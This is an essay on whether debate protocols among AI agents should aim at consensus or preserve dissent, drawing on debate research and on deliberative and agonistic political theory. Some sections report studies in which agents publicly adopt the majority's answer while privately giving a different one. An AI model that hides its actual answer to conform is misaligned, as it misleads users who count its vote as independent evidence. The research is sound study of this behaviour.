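# Consensus or preserved dissent as the aim of deliberation among AI agents

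## How AI agents deliberate, and where the aim enters

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents discuss a question before the system answers it. Each agent is a running instance of a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), with its own instructions and messages. Developers use debate mainly to get more accurate answers, for instance in mathematics, medical diagnosis, fact-checking and code review. Some also use it on ethical and political questions, where accuracy is only part of what matters. A debate protocol is the set of rules for who sees what, what the agents have to do, when the debate ends and how it produces an answer.

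A protocol's designer has to decide whether to push the agents toward consensus, where all of them state the same answer, or to keep dissent, an answer or a reason that differs from what most of the agents state, and pass it on to the person who asked. Researchers disagree on whether a debate has to aim at agreement. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found one influential early definition in which the agents arrive at a common final answer and another that does not require them to agree.

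### A debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the first protocols, which is also the simplest, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They mostly used three copies of one model debating for two rounds. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) had two agents argue opposite sides while a third acted as judge.

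In Du and colleagues' version, each agent first answers the question alone. The program then copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's next prompt, with a request for an updated answer. This step repeats for a number of rounds set by the designer, and then the program extracts one answer.

Their paper gives a small example. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. Working alone, one agent answered 225 and the other answered 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the other agent's solution, the first accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and changed its answer to 560. In the next round it reached 595. Du and colleagues also report debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one,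 and others in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

Later protocols differ in details such as speaking order. Motger and colleagues coded 151 approaches from 141 studies, some of which tested several. Agents speak at the same time in 47.0% of these approaches and one after another in 42.4%. In most of the approaches, every agent sees every message word for word.

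### Four places where the aim enters

"Aiming at consensus" can refer to four settings of a protocol: the instructions, the stopping rule, the choice of answer, and the record.

Instructions set out what the agents should seek, and small changes in wording matter. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that offered those opinions "as additional advice". With the second wording, agents took longer to agree but gave better final answers. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, varied the aim more explicitly. They told agents to answer honestly or to value team cohesion, or gave them neither instruction. Agents under stronger pressure toward cohesion more often stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one.

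The stopping rule is the condition under which the debate ends. It may be a fixed number of rounds, unanimity, a weaker form of agreement, or a judge's decision. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper mainly about training agents, describes a debate that stops as soon as more than half of the agents give the same answer. If the rounds run out first, the output is drawn at random from the remaining candidates. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) observes that nearly every protocol limits the number of rounds, because agents that never agree would otherwise debate forever.

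The next step is to choose the answer. Among the 97 approaches for which Motger and colleagues could identify a method, 46.4% took a majority vote and 20.6% required a unanimous answer. Most of the rest used a judge's evaluation, numerical scores, weighted votes or averages. The survey defines this step as producing a single final response, so a protocol that returns two competing answers has no obvious place in its scheme. Tillmann warns that papers sometimes leave it unclear whether "consensus" means that nobody disagrees or only that most agents agree.

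Finally, the record is whatever the protocol delivers or stores besides the answer. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a jury of agents scores another AI agent's behaviour. When the highest and lowest scores on a criterion differ by more than a set threshold, the jurors can score it again, with or without discussion. The stated goal is "not to force unanimity", and the system keeps any remaining disagreement in the record as a signal for auditors.

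A designer can set the agents' instructions, the stopping rule and the form of the output separately. Liang and colleagues told their debaters that they need not fully agree and instructed one side to oppose the other, yet the judge could end the debate early and always returned one answer. That protocol encourages dissent in the discussion but omits it from the output. The legal-reasoning protocols in *L-MAD* (2026) separate the stopping rule from the choice of the answer. One requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority at the turn limit; another collects ranked votes after a discussion in which the agents need not converge. A designer could also reverse Liang's arrangement by telling agents to seek agreement and reporting whatever they could not settle.

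The settings interact. Agents instructed to agree will satisfy a unanimity rule sooner and leave less dissent to record.

Debate rules can also make agents converge without telling them to agree. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three agents estimate the effect of world events on inflation and varied only what each agent saw and which agents spoke. Their estimates converged most when a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. This may be partly arithmetic, because an agent that is silent in the last round adds nothing to the spread. The study was small (20 events, each run five times), and it measured agreement but not accuracy.

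### Five agents, split three to two

Suppose a city council asks five agents whether to close a shopping street to cars. Answering separately, three recommend closing it and two recommend keeping it open, citing deliveries and residents who cannot walk far. Four protocols would handle this split as follows.

| Protocol | When the discussion ends | What the council receives |
|---|---|---|
| Debate until all agree | When all five state the same answer | One answer, with no sign that the agents were ever divided |
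| Fixed rounds, then a majority vote | After, say, three rounds | "Close it", if no agent has moved |
| Set of open answers | After, say, three rounds | Both answers with the reasons for each, and no choice between them |
| Majority vote with a minority report | After, say, three rounds | "Close it", plus the answer that lost and the worries about deliveries and access |

If the agents debate until all agree, the two might still prevail, since one good argument could persuade the other three. The council cannot tell from the answer alone which side gave way, or why. If neither side gives way, the result depends on the fallback. Three votes out of five would still fall short under a two-thirds rule. Under the *ARLArena* rule, there would be no discussion, because three of the five already agree after answering alone. The program would return "close it" before any agent had read about the deliveries.

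The set of open answers leaves the choice to the council, which is useful if the council wanted to know its options. A program that has to act within a second has little use for such a set. A minority report still gives that program an answer to act on, but it makes the output longer, and somebody has to read it.

### Known answers and contested questions

The same split among agents should be judged differently in the gem problem and the street closure. The gem problem has a known answer, so if three agents answer 595 and two answer 560, the experimenters can look up the correct total and score the protocol against it. Dissent is useful there if it corrects a wrong majority, or at least warns that the majority may be wrong. The street closure is a contested question, meaning that informed people disagree about it because their values differ. Shopkeepers, cyclists and people who use wheelchairs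 can accept every fact about the street and still want different things, and there is no answer key.

On a question with a known answer, agreement among agents is evidence of correctness, and its strength depends on how they came to agree. On a contested question, agreement might reflect a value that all the affected people share, but it might also be a compromise or a leaning that the agents share and the residents do not. A unanimous panel of five agents therefore does not show that the residents agree.

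Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that when agents from three model families discussed ethical and news questions, their positions converged while as many as 72% of the facts needed to understand the issue dropped out of the discussion. The final positions stayed close to the underlying models' initial leanings. A council that received only the common position would lack facts it needed to judge for itself.

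Motger and colleagues found that designers mostly use votes for mathematics and logic, but tend to hand the decision to a judge model on subjective tasks. A judge can weigh the agents' arguments instead of only counting their answers. But on a contested question, it also replaces a split among five agents with the judge's preference.

Many practical questions mix the two kinds. How much traffic the closure would divert is a factual question that the council could answer after a trial month, but whether cleaner air is worth longer delivery routes is a question of values. A single vote on "close it or not" combines both questions, so an observer cannot tell whether the two dissenting agents expected a different effect or gave the same effect a different weight.

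### When agreement is not evidence

For a question with a known answer, one can calculate how strongly agreement would support an answer in the ideal case. In that case there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same factor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this in logarithms, so that the votes add up. In a three-to-two split, two votes on each side cancel and one is left. If *p* is 0.7, the majority is therefore right with probability 0.7, the same as for a single agent. A vote of five to none would raise that probability to about 0.986.

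This all depends on the agents' votes being independent. If the five agents are always right or wrong together, their unanimous vote has a 0.7 chance of being right, the same as a single vote.

Discussion can destroy independence through conformity, in which an agent changes its stated answer because others disagree, not because their reasons persuaded it. If two agents join a majority of three only because it is the majority, the tally goes from 3–2 to 5–0. A user who treats those as five independent votes raises their confidence in the answer from 0.7 to 0.986, although no agent has learned anything. If the two had instead found an error in their own calculation, their change would be some evidence for the majority's answer. The final tally is the same in both cases, and even a full transcript can leave doubt about why an agent changed its answer. In the gem problem, though, the first agent's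 detour through 560 suggests that it had taken in a reason and not just an answer.

Researchers have tried to detect dissent that an agent's stated answer doesn't show. Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent the question again in a separate query and told it that nobody would see the reply. An agent that states the majority's answer but gives a different one in private is withholding its dissent. They treat the private reply as a second measurement and do not claim that it shows what the model "really" believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that take two steps of reasoning and found that models still represented their original intermediate step while stating the majority's answer, though this doesn't show belief either. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not.

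Agents can also agree for bad reasons before they exchange any messages. In 81.5% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed, all the agents in a debate ran on the same model. Copies of a model have the same training data and learned habits, and they differ mostly through randomness in how they pick words. If that model tends to misread "35 fewer rubies than diamonds", several copies may well arrive at the same wrong total. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) states the problem formally by showing that if the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through a shared internal representation of the material, their agreement cannot recover information that the representation leaves out.

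Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so better models can't be counted on to make more independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback as causes, but did not isolate their effects.

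A common way to express the loss is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent voters. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied this kind of measure to ten AI judges and got 3.51, so even their unanimous verdict counted as about three and a half independent votes.

Debate can further reduce the effective number of independent voters. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that had debated for twelve rounds counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had spent the same number of rounds reconsidering alone. The measure falls whenever agents become right or wrong together, so three agents would score close to one even if they had all understood the correct proof. A user who sees three matching answers after a long debate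 should therefore give them little more weight than a single answer.

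## The political case for consensus and for lasting disagreement

Agreement may be valuable even when it is poor evidence of a correct answer, because people who have to live under a decision may have a claim to one they can all accept. Theories of deliberative democracy build on that claim and trace the authority of laws to reasoned discussion among citizens, not only to votes. Their agonistic critics hold that reasoning cannot remove political conflict, and that a democracy should sustain that conflict between adversaries who accept each other as legitimate. Both camps wrote about citizens, so parts of their arguments may not apply to AI agents.

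### Agreement as the test of a law

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the most elaborate case for consensus. Under the discourse principle in his book *Between Facts and Norms*, a norm of action is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*). Under a second principle, which applies this idea to legislation, a statute can claim legitimacy only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a process of discussion and lawmaking that itself has a legal basis.

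Habermas bases his case for consensus on what people do when they argue. Someone who tells her neighbours that the town ought to close a shopping street to cars is claiming to be right, and she commits herself to giving reasons if they ask. If they dispute the claim, they can enter what Habermas calls discourse, which is speech that aims at a consensus based on reasons. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, make new ones, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. If everyone accepts a proposal under these rules, it has met the objections of the people with the most to lose from it, which a majority vote cannot guarantee.

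The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (1999), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, attacks this view but summarises it fairly. She notes that it depends on distinguishing "mere agreement" from "rational consensus". If residents who cannot walk far drop their objection to the closure because they are tired of arguing, the town has mere agreement. The same is true of AI agents that adopt an answer only because most of the others hold it. A designer therefore cannot cite Habermas to support a unanimity rule without showing how the agents came to agree.

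Habermas tests a law by asking whether people could agree to it, and he does not require citizens to keep deliberating until nobody objects. Bohman observes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas embeds the principles of participatory democracy in an account of legal and political institutions rather than defending it directly. In that account, parliaments, courts and administrations make the decisions, influenced by a much looser public debate.

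Habermas also accepts that some conflicts will not end in agreement. He separates questions of justice, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest, from questions about the good life, whose answers depend on a community's values. When interest groups disagree over who gets how much, he thinks they need to bargain. Whether the council may cut some residents off from the only pharmacy is a question of justice, while the number of hours for deliveries is something to bargain over. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, in *The consensus paradox*, report that Habermas counts a bargained compromise as legitimate to the extent that it can pass a test in moral discourse. Unlike a consensus, a compromise leaves the parties still disagreeing. Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, describes parties who keep their own judgements but settle on an option that does not fully convince them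 because the decision cannot wait.

The weakest step in Habermas's theory is his attempt to derive a demand for universal agreement from the rules of argument. Under the principle he tried to derive, everyone affected by a moral norm must be able to accept how its general observance would affect everyone's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and Habermas later presented the principle as a hypothesis. One can therefore accept that everyone should be heard and still doubt that a norm must be one everyone could agree to. Some critics go further and deny that there is any common good for citizens to agree on.

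The American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a similar test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). As Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer quote it, an outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be "the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". This is stronger than the discourse principle because it makes possible agreement sufficient for legitimacy as well as necessary. Cohen later added that participants should argue from considerations that others, as free and equal people, have reason to accept. A shopkeeper who wants to keep the cars could argue that the town needs shops within reach of people who cannot cycle, but not simply that drivers spend more in her shop.

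Cohen expected this kind of argument to change what people want, because people form their preferences partly while reasoning together. Once the shopkeeper has put her case in terms of access, she might find that a delivery service would provide it. But he did not expect discussion to end every disagreement. When it produces no reasons that convince everyone, citizens vote under some form of majority rule.

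### Arguing as though agreement were possible

The political scientist Michael Neblo defends the ideal of consensus without predicting that anyone will reach it. In a passage that Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer quote, he says deliberation makes sense as a rational activity only if people "act as if we could achieve consensus". If participants had no hope of persuading one another, they would only be exchanging prejudices, and discussion would have little advantage over counting the preferences they started with.

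Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer develop the point from a requirement that most deliberative theories share, that people justify to each other the laws they want to impose. Justifying a position to someone means trying to persuade them, so if everyone must justify their position to everyone else, each participant is aiming at a consensus based on their own arguments. The requirement also means that a participant who cannot say why the best available argument fails should give up the position it defeats.

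Neblo's argument about what each speaker should try to do is persuasive, but it does not settle how the discussion should end. A speaker who only wants the group to agree can succeed by giving in, whereas one who wants to convince the others cannot. An AI agent instructed to make its case and yield only to a better argument is doing roughly what Neblo has in mind. If it is instructed to reach agreement, it has a reason to change its answer that is unrelated to the question.

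The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that the philosopher Christopher McMahon found in Habermas. If a norm becomes valid only through a joint judgement, and each participant must therefore suspend judgement until all the others have judged, then nobody has a reason to judge from their own perspective and the group has nothing to start from. In McMahon's less demanding alternative reading, people judge independently which norm would satisfy everyone's interests, and then find that they agree. AI agents instructed only to support whatever the group can accept would likewise have nothing to start from. Most protocols avoid this by having each agent answer before it reads the others' answers.

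### What a consensus leaves out

Mouffe denies that a fully rational consensus is possible even in principle. She starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that people can agree in their opinions only if they already agree in much of what they do, including how they use words and what they accept as a reason. Rules of procedure summarise such practices. Residents can follow the rule that the better argument should win only if they share some sense of what a good argument is, which comes from a particular way of life. No procedure is therefore neutral between all ways of life. Wittgenstein wrote that persuasion comes "at the end of reasons", when two principles conflict too deeply for reasons to settle the matter.

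Mouffe's second argument draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, as Slavoj Žižek interprets him. On this view, words form a stable field of meaning only around some term whose authority rests on nothing but its own assertion. Removing that arbitrary term would make discussion break down rather than become freer. Her argument from Wittgenstein does not depend on Lacan's theory of language. Mouffe concludes from both arguments that the conditions that make discussion possible also prevent it from being free of power, so the obstacles to Habermas's ideal are not practical ones such as lack of time.

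She describes every consensus as a "temporary result of a provisional hegemony", where hegemony means a pattern of power that people have come to see as natural. Each one "always entails some form of exclusion". Her example is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whom the philosopher Stanley Cavell had used in an argument against John Rawls. Rawls required people who express resentment to show why an institution is unjust or how others have injured them. Nora cannot do this in terms the people around her would accept, and the moral consensus itself deprives her of a voice. A council that counts only money and time could similarly deprive a resident of a voice when she says she would no longer feel at home in the centre of town.

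The political theorist Iris Marion Young made the related argument that the demand for unity favours dominant groups and can oppress or exclude other people's interests, ideas and identities. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, counts her among the theorists who wanted deliberation to include storytelling and rhetoric as well as formal argument. Habermas can reply that his rules already let everyone express desires and needs, but this only partly answers the objection, because nobody may treat a person's story as a reason even when the rules allow it.

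Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, a struggle between enemies who would destroy each other, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries who oppose each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She thinks the task of democratic politics is to turn antagonism into agonism. Adversaries can compromise, but she calls their compromises "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". One may even adopt the other's view, though she thinks this is less like losing an argument than like the conversion that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn saw in scientists who adopt a new paradigm. If parties offer no real alternatives, she expects people to lose interest in politics or to regroup around identities and moral values on which they will not negotiate. She links the growth of the extreme right in the 1990s to this lack of alternatives, but does not test this diagnosis against other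 causes.

Mouffe (2013), in *Agonistics*, still held that the search for a consensus without exclusion has to be abandoned. Yet "exclusion" can mean excluding options or excluding people. Every decision excludes options, since a street cannot be both open and closed to cars at noon, but it need not exclude people. Residents who wanted cars may have had a full hearing and lost. Mouffe's best answer is again the case of Nora, because the terms of a discussion can shut a person out while everyone present believes that she has had her say. The case shows that a consensus can hide the exclusion of people, which is a good reason to look for such exclusion, but not that every consensus does.

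Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer object that critics of consensus often exaggerate how deep disagreements go. Cultural differences are more often political conflicts over several issues, some of which people can settle. They are rarely clashes between moral systems with nothing in common. For instance, the two agents that wanted to keep the shopping street open objected to specific effects on deliveries and access, and a council could address both without anyone having to change their basic views.

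Mouffe's view also depends on some agreement. Adversaries differ from enemies because they share an allegiance to liberty and equality, although they interpret these principles differently, and she calls the result a "conflictual consensus". In a longer version of the essay under the same title, Mouffe (2000) says that a democracy must limit the confrontation it treats as legitimate. By her own reasoning, these limits exclude people who reject liberty or equality altogether. She accepts this and asks only that democrats admit that the boundary is political, instead of presenting it as a demand of reason or morality. Her remaining disagreement with Habermas is over whether anyone could justify the boundary to everyone it affects, though both want citizens on the losing side to keep the right to argue.

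### Agreement short of consensus

Several theorists have looked for forms of agreement that leave the main disagreement unresolved. One is what Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call deliberative disagreement. In the definition that Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer cite, citizens continue to differ about basic moral principles while they look for a resolution that each side can justify to the other. Suppose some residents put the freedom to drive first and others put clean air first. They might agree to close the street except to disabled drivers, and the council would explain the decision with reasons that both sides recognise as reasons, though neither has changed its principles.

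James Bohman's plural agreement is a weaker standard, under which the parties need only continue to cooperate in public deliberation while they disagree. The residents who lost the vote would bring their delivery figures to the review meeting a year later instead of blocking the street with vans. This depends on their having some chance of winning next time, or at least of getting changes made.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed meta-consensus, or agreement on which values, reasons or options are legitimate without agreement on what to choose. Flechtner describes three kinds, each of which a town could reach separately.

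| Kind of meta-consensus | What the residents agree on | What they can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Normative (values) | Clean air, access for people who cannot walk far and the survival of the shops all matter | Which of these should come first |
| Epistemic (beliefs) | More traffic in side streets and fewer customers are both credible effects | How large each effect will be |
| Preference (options) | Closing the street all day, closing it outside delivery hours and leaving it open are all acceptable choices | Which to choose |

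A town that has all three would still have to vote. But it could first ask residents separately how they weigh the values and what effects they expect, because a single vote on the closure combines their answers to both questions.

The Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner describes, is an attempt to measure meta-consensus. It uses a survey before and after a discussion to compare participants' reasons with their choices. A group scores well if participants who see the issue in much the same way favour similar options and those who see it very differently are further apart in their choices. A group can therefore score well without agreeing on anything. Flechtner used a language model to draft survey statements from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health-care costs. Such a survey can show whether people connect reasons and choices in a common way, but it cannot reveal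 a consideration that nobody included in it.

Meta-consensus may not satisfy either side of the older dispute. It still excludes some proposals as unacceptable, and Mouffe could ask who decided to exclude them. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer place the middle positions between political compromise and full consensus, and argue that most supporters of these positions still treat more agreement as better. They also warn that the closer a group comes to consensus, the worse its later discussions may become.

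### When agents only solve a problem

Habermas, Cohen and Mouffe all argue from the standing of people whom a decision binds. Such people have interests, they must obey the result, and others owe them a justification or at least the right to oppose it. None of this is true of five agents adding up the gems in a chest. Their answer, 595, is not a norm that binds them or anyone else. If a protocol discards one agent's total, it wrongs nobody, unless AI systems have morally important interests of their own, a possibility that these theories did not address.

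Mouffe's argument does not apply here either. She defends lasting conflict because values and identities are plural, and the number of gems depends on neither. An outvoted agent has no right of opposition that the protocol must respect. On such a question, a designer who wants to push agents to agree, or to preserve their dissent, has to show that doing so makes answers more accurate or errors easier to catch. Hélène Landemore and Scott Page defend lasting disagreement in prediction on such grounds.

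Part of Neblo's argument still applies to AI agents, because it concerns giving reasons as well as the authority of laws. If agents exchanged proofs but could never change each other's answers, a vote would come out the same as if they had worked alone. This supports openness to reasons, but not a rule that agents must deliberate until they all agree.

AI agents can both solve problems and decide for people within a single subject area. A panel that estimates the chance of a tumour is solving a problem. If it then recommends a treatment that offers a longer life with more pain, it has made a trade-off that the patient might make differently, so her consent matters however accurate the estimate was.

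### When agents speak for people

Suppose the council gives five agents the profiles of a shopkeeper, a cyclist, a wheelchair user, a parent and a retired teacher. After three rounds, they all recommend closing the street outside delivery hours, although no resident has agreed to the closure.

This gap is serious for Habermas (1998), who, in a passage on Kant, criticises the assumption that each individual can imagine himself into everyone else's situation. Where people's lives and interests differ, everyone must be able to test a norm from their own understanding of self and world. Five copies of one language model resemble the solitary reasoner Habermas had in mind, because all five have the same learned habits. The profiles may vary the arguments, but Wan and colleagues found that debating agents ended up close to their models' initial leanings, which is a reason to doubt that the final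 position is the residents' own.

Habermas's own theory contains a reply to this. Real discussions can never include everyone affected, and some of those people are not yet born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore lets participants argue on behalf of absent people by imagining their points of view. Critics answer that this nearly erases the difference between a real dialogue and one person's thought experiment. A designer might add that if a council member may speak for future residents, an agent may speak for a wheelchair user. But Habermas needs the allowance because some people cannot take part, whereas the wheelchair user can, and the council could ask her directly.

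The word "could" in the discourse principle leaves a more modest role for the agents. Their agreement might serve as a prediction that residents could agree on the same proposal after a fair discussion. A prediction can be wrong, so somebody has to ask the residents, and their answer should prevail over the agents'. The Habermas Machine, a language-model system that drafts group statements, includes this step by asking people to judge its drafts.

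Bargaining also requires the authority to make concessions. In a compromise, as Zanetti describes it, the parties keep their own judgements and settle for less than they wanted. A trade association can do this for shopkeepers who have given it a mandate. An agent with a shopkeeper's profile has no such mandate, so it cannot accept a ban on deliveries after ten o'clock on the shopkeepers' behalf. A protocol that uses such agents to explore possible deals should label the result a proposed compromise and list what each side would give up. Calling it a consensus would imply that the shopkeepers had changed their minds.

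Mouffe's theory fits agents even less well, because she thinks that political positions are part of who people are. For a citizen, going over to the adversary's side is something like a conversion. An agent can switch from defending cars to defending bicycles in a single round without giving anything up, and its switch does not change any shopkeeper's position. Keeping two agents at odds also does not achieve what she wants from conflict, because their quarrel gives residents no outlet for their passions and does not teach them to treat each other as adversaries. Preserved dissent would serve her purpose only if it brought real opponents and their reasons before the people who decide.

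Her question about exclusion does carry over, and it applies before the debate begins, when somebody chooses the profiles. None of the five is a delivery driver, so drivers would have no say even if the agents followed every rule of fair discussion and reached unanimity. Preserving all the dissent among those five agents would not give drivers a say either. The remedy would be to let people who are missing from the list demand a place on it, much as Habermas's followers let excluded people claim a place in the discussion if they can show that a norm affects them.

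Some of the middle positions suit AI agents better than others. Bohman's plural agreement makes sense for neighbours who will have to deal with each other next year, but agents that stop running when the program ends have no future cooperation to maintain. Gutmann and Thompson's idea is more useful as a requirement on the text that the council receives, which should justify the recommendation in terms that the losing residents could accept as reasons. Meta-consensus suits agents best, because they can draft the lists of values, beliefs and options without claiming anyone's consent. Residents can then strike out entries or add any that the agents missed.

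The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that commitments to deliberation and to democracy may not always be compatible. A panel of agents could easily deliberate without being democratic. It might consider more arguments than a town meeting would in a month and still have no authority to close the street. The council has that authority, and if it adopts the panel's recommendation, it cannot defend the closure to the delivery drivers by saying that the agents were unanimous.

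## When disagreement helps a group find the truth

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for preserving disagreement even when the majority is right. Unless people seriously contest a true opinion, he wrote, most of those who accept it will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice" (quoted in Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer) and will hardly understand the grounds for it. This matters because people need to know the reasons for a conclusion to tell where it stops applying. Councillors who remember that closing a street worked last time, but not why, cannot judge whether it would work on a street with a tram line.

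Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side. In the gem problem, for example, once an agent has worked out the correct total, an opponent who defends 560 does little to improve its understanding of the answer. The value of disagreement therefore depends partly on the question, and later theorists of group reasoning have tried to specify how.

### Solving a problem and making a prediction

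In *Deliberation and disagreement* (2015), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page judge the outcome of a discussion only by the quality of the decisions it leads to. They conclude that consensus is ideal when a group has to solve a problem, but usually undesirable when it has to predict something.

*The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) summarises the three meanings of consensus that their argument distinguishes. Consensus can be a goal participants pursue, the rule that ends their discussion, or the outcome of an ideal discussion in which they pursued something else, such as the truth. The designer of a debate among AI agents can set the goal and the stopping rule, but not the outcome.

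The first two meanings face objections that the third avoids. Making agreement the goal puts pressure on participants to agree whatever they have learned, and requiring unanimity gives each of them a veto. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out that a unanimity rule can also lead a juror to vote guilty against her own reading of the evidence. She may reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty, and that eleven such votes would be strong evidence of guilt. If the others reason the same way, the rule protects innocent defendants less well than it seems to.

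Estlund and Landemore illustrate problem solving with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror doubts that the defendant is guilty. He produces a cheap knife that he bought near the court and that looks just like the supposedly unusual murder weapon. A juror who grew up in a slum explains how people use a switchblade, and the jury works out from marks on an eyewitness's nose that she normally wears glasses. Each point is hard to discover but easy to appreciate once somebody makes it. When all twelve finally vote not guilty, their agreement is a "marker" of truth because it indicates that nobody knows or can construct a better account.

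A correct prediction is harder to recognise. Suppose the council asks how many cars will use the side streets a year after it closes the shopping street. One adviser reasons from a similar town, another from a count of current journeys, and a third from how drivers usually respond to longer trips. Each method leaves something out, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. If the advisers settle on one method, they lose whatever only the other two take into account.

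For such cases, Landemore and Page recommend positive dissensus, or disagreement worth keeping because it makes the combined prediction more accurate. It applies when the logic and evidence for several models are about equally strong, so it doesn't justify keeping a model that discussion has refuted. The advisers can still correct each other's facts before giving separate predictions for the council to combine.

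Landemore had earlier argued, in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2009), that a group can discuss first and vote afterwards. She imagines friends lost in a forest. After some discussion they agree to keep walking together, but they disagree about whether to go north or north-west. The discussion has reduced an open problem to a choice between two predictions, which they settle by voting.

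Landemore's case for voting draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how a majority can be more reliable than its members. If each voter is right 51% of the time and votes independently, the odds that the majority is right depend on its lead in votes. A majority of six to four has a 52% chance of being right, while the odds that a majority of 600 to 400 is right are about 3,000 to one. She admits that she finds the assumption of independence the hardest to defend. Discussion before the vote threatens independence further, so the discussion has to improve the voters' judgement enough to make up for the loss.

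### What the problem-solving argument assumes

Landemore's account of problem solving also draws on a theorem that Page and the economist Lu Hong published in 2004. Under the theorem's conditions, a randomly selected group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. Part of the controversy over the theorem is about whether unanimity is good evidence.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which have values of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One agent, here called Ann, can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Another, here called Ben, can only improve *b* to *c*. Ann does better on average when each works alone, but if she starts from *a*, she stops at *b*, and so would any number of her clones. Together, Ann gets from *a* to *b*, Ben gets from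 *b* to *c*, and Ann gets from *c* to *d*. Neither can improve on *d*, so they stop in agreement.

Ann's clones would also stop in agreement, at *b*. An observer who saw only that everyone agreed could not tell whether the group had found the best option or was stuck at a worse one. Copies of one language model risk getting stuck at the same point because they tend to share the same gaps.

Romaniega objects that the theorem's assumptions almost contain its conclusion. It assumes that all the solvers rank the options the same way, that none ever replaces an option with a worse one, and that for every option short of the best, at least one available solver can find an improvement. He argues that the theorem depends on someone being able to make progress where the others are stuck, rather than on diversity as such. He finds that ability matters more than diversity under assumptions he considers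 more realistic. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticizes what he calls the "oracle assumption", roughly the idea that participants can tell which of two proposals is better. He thinks this assumption underestimates the complexity of political problems. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, themselves describe the theorem as more controversial than Condorcet's.

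These objections narrow Landemore and Page's claim about problem solving without refuting it. Consensus can still be good evidence if participants reliably recognise a better solution and at least one of them can find it. Both conditions can fail even on questions with a known answer, as in the debates where Du and colleagues' agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer. On a contested question, participants don't rank the solutions the same way. A resident who puts access first and another who puts clean air first may each see the other's improvement as a step backwards.

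### How errors cancel in an average

The case for positive dissensus rests on an identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, which holds for any set of numerical predictions:

(mean − truth)² = average of (prediction − truth)² − average of (prediction − mean)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's average prediction. On the right, the first term is the members' average squared error, and the second is the variance, which measures how far their predictions spread around the mean. Suppose the truth is 50 and three people predict 40, 55 and 70, so their mean is 55.

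| Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 | 100 | 225 |
| 55 | 25 | 0 |
| 70 | 400 | 225 |
| Average | 175 | 150 |

The group's squared error is 25, which is the members' average squared error (175) minus the variance of their predictions (150). Because variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The mean doesn't always beat the best member, and here it only ties with the person who predicted 55.

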